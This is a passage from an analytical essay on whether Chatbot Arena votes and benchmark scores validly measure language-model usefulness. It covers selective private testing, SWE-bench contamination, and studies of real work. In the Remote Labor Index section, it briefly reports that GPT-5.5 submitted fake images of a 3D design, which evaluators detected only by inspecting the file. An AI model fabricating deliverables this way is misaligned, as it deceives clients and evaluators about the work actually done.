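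The more important disagreement is about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues summarize their simulation as showing a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which they had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that gain disappears as new votes come in.

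Luck alone could plausibly produce LMArena's figure. With 3,000 votes, the rough formula gives a standard error of 6.3 points, and the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. New votes would correct this because they contain new random errors.

Fresh votes would not correct a real difference in how much voters like the variants. LMArena argues that any larger gain must come from substantial improvements to a model, and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. This is true if "best" means most popular with voters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 27 variants differ in correctness and in charm, that the two are unrelated, and that each contributes a standard deviation of 10 points to the score. The most popular variant would be about 28 points above average, with about 14 of those points coming from charm, and the whole gain would remain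 in fresh votes. This kind of selection is a more serious problem for validity than luck.

Llama 4 shows that companies do optimise for votes. Meta entered a version on Arena that the site described, in a statement quoted by Willison, as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and Arena added the publicly released version as a separate entry. The customised version was also one of the models that fell in the ranking when Arena corrected for style and tone.

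### Training on Arena's data

Companies also receive conversations from the site, in unequal amounts. Based on how often each company's models took part in battles, Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. On its busiest day, a model from either company appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small start-up.

LMArena replies that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that open models account for 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% Singh and colleagues claimed. The two sides seem to define "open" differently. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at about 9% and models that only publish their weights at 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

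To find out whether Arena data help, Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from Arena. They tested the versions on Arena-Hard, which uses a judge model instead of voters. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefits on other tasks.

LMArena objects that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts without human votes, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between the two, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues later found much weaker agreement with a different judge. The gain therefore can't be converted into Arena points. The result is still informative, because a model became much better at satisfying the judge without improving much at other things.

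### What Arena has changed

Arena has accepted some of the criticisms. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that Arena had effectively withdrawn from battles, though it had officially listed only 47. Arena now keeps a public list of withdrawn models. Withdrawals matter for the scores because the Bradley-Terry model relies on chains of comparisons, which weaken when older models are no longer compared with new ones. In July 2025, Arena also improved its weighting scheme to keep frequently shown models from having too much influence on the fit.

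To deal with lucky scores, LMArena first promised to mark a score as provisional if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Its *Leaderboard Policy* required 2,000 fresh votes after release to remove the mark. Since September 2025, any model that LMArena tested anonymously before release has a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes.

Singh and colleagues asked for stricter rules that would limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time and require every score to be published. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes neither rule. Companies may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any they don't want. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models, so the practice is common. The changes deal fairly well with luck, but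 companies can still select the variant that voters find most charming.

### Inflation in votes and in altmetrics

People with something to gain can also inflate altmetrics easily, since publicity or extra accounts can raise the counts without any change to the paper. Blind votes are harder to inflate without cheating, because a company has to make voters prefer the model's answers. This gives some protection, since making the model more accurate is one way to do that, but longer answers, a warmer tone and careful selection among variants may take less work. This suggests that the relationship between votes and accuracy could weaken as companies put more effort into winning votes, so a correlation measured on older models may overstate how well votes indicate accuracy in newer ones.

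## Whether benchmark scores are a sound criterion for votes

When votes and benchmark scores disagree, the benchmark could be at fault rather than the votes. Validating votes against benchmark scores assumes that models with higher scores tend to be more capable. Researchers could check the equivalent assumption for papers against experts' grades, but few benchmarks have had a comparable check.

### What benchmark papers establish

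In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for keywords, then had a language model discard off-topic papers. Twenty-nine experts divided up the rest and answered 21 questions about each benchmark, such as what its creators wanted to measure, where they got the tasks and how they scored the answers.

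| What the paper or benchmark did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were of concepts that researchers understand in different ways, such as harmlessness. Many benchmarks also used whatever questions were easily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

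They recommend that a benchmark's creators define what they want to measure, say what the definition leaves out, and choose tasks that represent everything the definition includes. The creators should also check that other skills, such as following a strict answer format, aren't driving the scores. The remaining advice is to state the limits of reused questions, test whether models saw the questions in training, report uncertainty, study the models' errors, and explain how the tasks relate to real use.

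Whether a benchmark meets this standard depends on what people claim it measures. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, although exposure to its questions in training has probably raised scores. They are less sure that it measures logical reasoning, because its questions also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. An analyst who finds that votes correlate with GSM8K scores can therefore relate votes to school mathematics, but needs a further argument to relate them to reasoning.

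The review records only what papers report, and a good benchmark may come with a poor justification, so the review can't establish how many benchmarks are invalid. The experts' answers were also somewhat subjective. Two reviewers read each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Even so, nearly half of the benchmarks it covers came with no evidence for the premise we would have to assume to validate votes against benchmark scores.

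### Choosing a benchmark

An analyst also has to decide which benchmark to compare votes with, and most of the benchmarks in AI companies' announcements appear in only one company's. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared for only one model. Correlating votes with scores requires many models with scores on the same test, so most of these benchmarks can't be used for this unless somebody else runs them on more models.

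Companies may also make their models look better by running many benchmarks and advertising the ones on which the models did best, much as they can test several variants on Arena and release the most popular. Baack and colleagues found that 36 of the benchmarks came wholly or partly from developers who used them to evaluate their own models. They did not observe companies discarding bad results, so the selective reporting described here is an inference.

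Developers don't agree on what benchmarks measure. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning, agents or "cost-efficient intelligence".

A benchmark's popularity does not show that it is sound. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of that benchmark in the 2025 announcements came after this criticism. Counting the companies that use a benchmark therefore has the same weakness as counting tweets about a paper.

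For safety, the choice of benchmark can reverse the result. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often had correlations near or below zero. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. No preference ranking could agree closely with both a benchmark that rewards refusing harmful requests and one that penalizes refusing harmless ones, so a low correlation with either would be weak evidence about the voters.

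### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Even a carefully made benchmark can stop being a good criterion. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and must change the code without access to the tests that decide whether the change works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after software developers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version, with three people checking each one.

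Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI had previously described the error rate as relatively low, and the page gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name missing from the problem description, so a correct repair fails if it uses another name. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests check repairs to three.

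The audit found about 82 faulty problems, which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark even if every problem outside the audit is sound. A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left hardly any room to distinguish better models.

Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. The problems come from public code that many companies use for training, and OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of specific fixes or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning contained information about the parameter memorized from the software's release notes.

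Thirty-one problems make up 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Some of the 31 solutions may have been good guesses, but exposure could clearly add as much to a score as half a year of apparent progress.

OpenAI is not a neutral judge of this benchmark, because its models compete on it and Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI published examples that others can check, including some that reflect badly on its own model.

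OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but about 30% of the tasks were broken. The more cautious of two reviews counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. A model that failed all of those could score at most 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some of these tasks had tests so lenient that incomplete repairs passed.

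These faults could push a correlation with votes in either direction. If exposure raises some models' scores without benefiting users, the correlation falls, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that users can't recognise good code. If the companies that collect the most training data also build the models people like best, exposure could raise the correlation. A correlation from 2024 may be reasonable evidence about that year's votes, but the same calculation two years later could mostly reflect the benchmark's declining validity.

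### Two views of what votes should measure

On one view, votes should agree with benchmarks because both should reflect capability. Someone who asks for a working program or a drug dose needs a correct answer, whether or not it reads well. Benchmarks have many faults, but they have answer keys, so pleasant writing can't earn credit for a wrong answer as it can with voters, who go by impression. If a model rises on Arena while its benchmark scores stay flat, the most likely explanation on this view is that voters are rewarding charm, as ChatGPT's users seem to have done with the GPT-4o update in April 2025.

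On the other view, votes measure usefulness or satisfaction, much of which benchmarks leave out. A useful assistant has to work out what a vague request means, give an answer of suitable length and explain it at the right level. Few benchmarks test these skills, because 81.3% of those in Bean and colleagues' review relied at least partly on exact answer matching. If votes and benchmarks agreed perfectly, the votes would be redundant, so a disagreement may reflect something the benchmark missed.

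The Apgar score for newborn babies, which Desai and colleagues use as an example for a different purpose, lends some support to this second view. It combines five signs of health that need not correlate with one another. If usefulness is a similar combination, accuracy is only one part of it, and the most accurate model need not be the most useful.

I think each view is right about a different construct. Votes can measure satisfaction without agreeing with a benchmark, but when they conflict with a sound benchmark on questions with known answers, the benchmark should usually take precedence. The dispute is about usefulness, which neither votes nor benchmarks measure directly. Users vote before they have run the program or acted on the advice, and benchmarks usually leave out users altogether.

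Like the claim that altmetrics capture societal impact, the second view needs support from a third measure, such as the results of real work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that votes and benchmark scores correlate at 0.7 across a set of models, benchmark scores correlate with results at 0.8, and votes correlate with results at 0.6. The adjustment that holds release date constant can also hold benchmark scores constant, and it leaves a correlation of only 0.09 between votes and results. The votes would then add almost nothing to the benchmark. If the benchmark's correlation with results were 0.6 instead, the adjusted figure would be 0.32, and voters would be noticing something useful that the benchmark doesn't measure. The same calculation with real data could settle much of the argument.

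### Code that passes tests but not review

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared SWE-bench Verified with real work by asking four software maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes from three of the benchmark's projects. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project, and these four did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgements. For this adjustment, METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI changes by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

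This gap alone doesn't make the benchmark a bad criterion for a ranking, because the order would be unaffected if every model's score were too high by the same amount. A greater concern is that models with almost equal scores had different faults. Of the 95 problems in the sample, Claude Opus 4 passed 60, GPT-5 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 63, yet METR judged GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. Programmers who preferred a Claude model to GPT-5 might have been responding to a real difference that the tests didn't measure.

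That would support the second view of votes, but only for voters who read code as carefully as a maintainer does. The study also gave each AI one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now old.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is less like an exam and more like paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced it in October 2025 because research benchmarks often test isolated skills and show little about automation, as Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains. It contains 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. Evaluators compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent did at least as well.

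The table gives the rates from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) and the number of projects each rate represents if the agent attempted all 240.

| Agent or model | Success rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 2.08% | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% | 7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
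| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

At first, the index was of little use as a criterion for votes, because only four projects separated Gemini 3 Pro from Manus 1.6 Max and a bit of luck could have changed their order. That problem has shrunk quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of projects, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That gap of almost 50 projects is far too large to attribute to luck.

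The agents did not all work under equal conditions, however. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, notes that Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other new models up to $50. The larger budget reflected Fable 5's higher prices. A second agent also inspected the work and sent it back for correction, so the results depend on both the model and the set-up around it.

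The same report describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators with AI judges, which the Center for AI Safety had calibrated on older models. The judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times, but ranked the models in roughly the right order. Judges can therefore badly misjudge the quality of work and still rank it fairly well, and ranking is the task Arena gives its voters.

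But some faults would distort a ranking too. On one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its design, and evaluators could discover this only by opening the model file and examining the geometry. Someone voting between two sets of images would probably have missed it. Like voters, the index's evaluators give human judgements, but they have professional work to compare against and are supposed to inspect everything a client would receive.

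Nobody seems to have correlated the index with Arena across a reasonable number of models. Such a correlation would need careful interpretation, because the index's freelance projects take a professional a median of 11.5 hours, and a model can be good at short answers without being good at long projects. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but warn that its projects are better defined and more self-contained than ordinary jobs.

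Work inside an organisation may be a stricter test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. The best benchmark results therefore don't guarantee acceptable work. Since all six models fell short, though, the result isn't evidence that the benchmarks rank them wrongly.

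### What people prefer and how well they work

The most direct evidence comes from studies that record both people's preferences and their performance. RealHumanEval, a 2024 study by Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, had more than 200 programmers solve coding tasks with different language models, through suggestions as they typed or a chat window. Models with better benchmark scores tended to make programmers more productive, but the gains were not proportional to the scores. Preferences, measured by how often programmers accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat, were a worse guide to performance. They were related to how helpful programmers found the model, but not reliably to how well they did the tasks.

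For those models and tasks, this suggests that benchmarks are a better sign of usefulness than preferences. But the study compared only a few models, all now obsolete, and each programmer worked with one model at most. Accepting a suggestion also differs from choosing the better of two anonymous answers. A programmer may accept a mediocre suggestion because it saves typing, but reject the same one if a better one is next to it.

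The gap between impressions and results was even larger in METR's trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

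People can therefore be wrong about whether a tool has helped them, even after using it for real work. An Arena voter usually has less evidence to judge by. But the developers were comparing work with AI to work without it, not one model with another. If they overestimated every tool by a similar amount, they might still have ranked the tools correctly. The trial is good evidence that satisfaction doesn't prove a benefit, but only indirect evidence against a ranking built from comparisons.

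AI may no longer slow developers down. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Developers from the first trial finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). New participants were an estimated 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The study was therefore most likely to miss the people and tasks that benefit most from AI.

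This complicates the trial's lesson about preferences. Developers who turn down paid work because they would have to work without AI strongly prefer using it, and some may be getting a large benefit that METR couldn't measure. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Making work less tedious could be a benefit even if the work takes just as long, and a study that records only time wouldn't measure it.

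In a May survey by METR (2026), participants reported working a median of three times as fast with AI, while their estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between impressions and results. The survey did not measure anyone's work, so it can't show whether people now judge AI more accurately than they did in early 2025.

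A better test of votes would combine the two kinds of study. Researchers could show each developer two anonymous answers to a task from the developer's own work, record which one the developer prefers, and then randomly assign one to be used. They would measure how long the task took and whether a maintainer accepted the result. If the preferred answers led to better work than the rejected ones, the votes would contain information about usefulness. The results would be most interesting when a developer preferred the model with the lower benchmark score, because they could show whether the vote or the benchmark better predicted the outcome.
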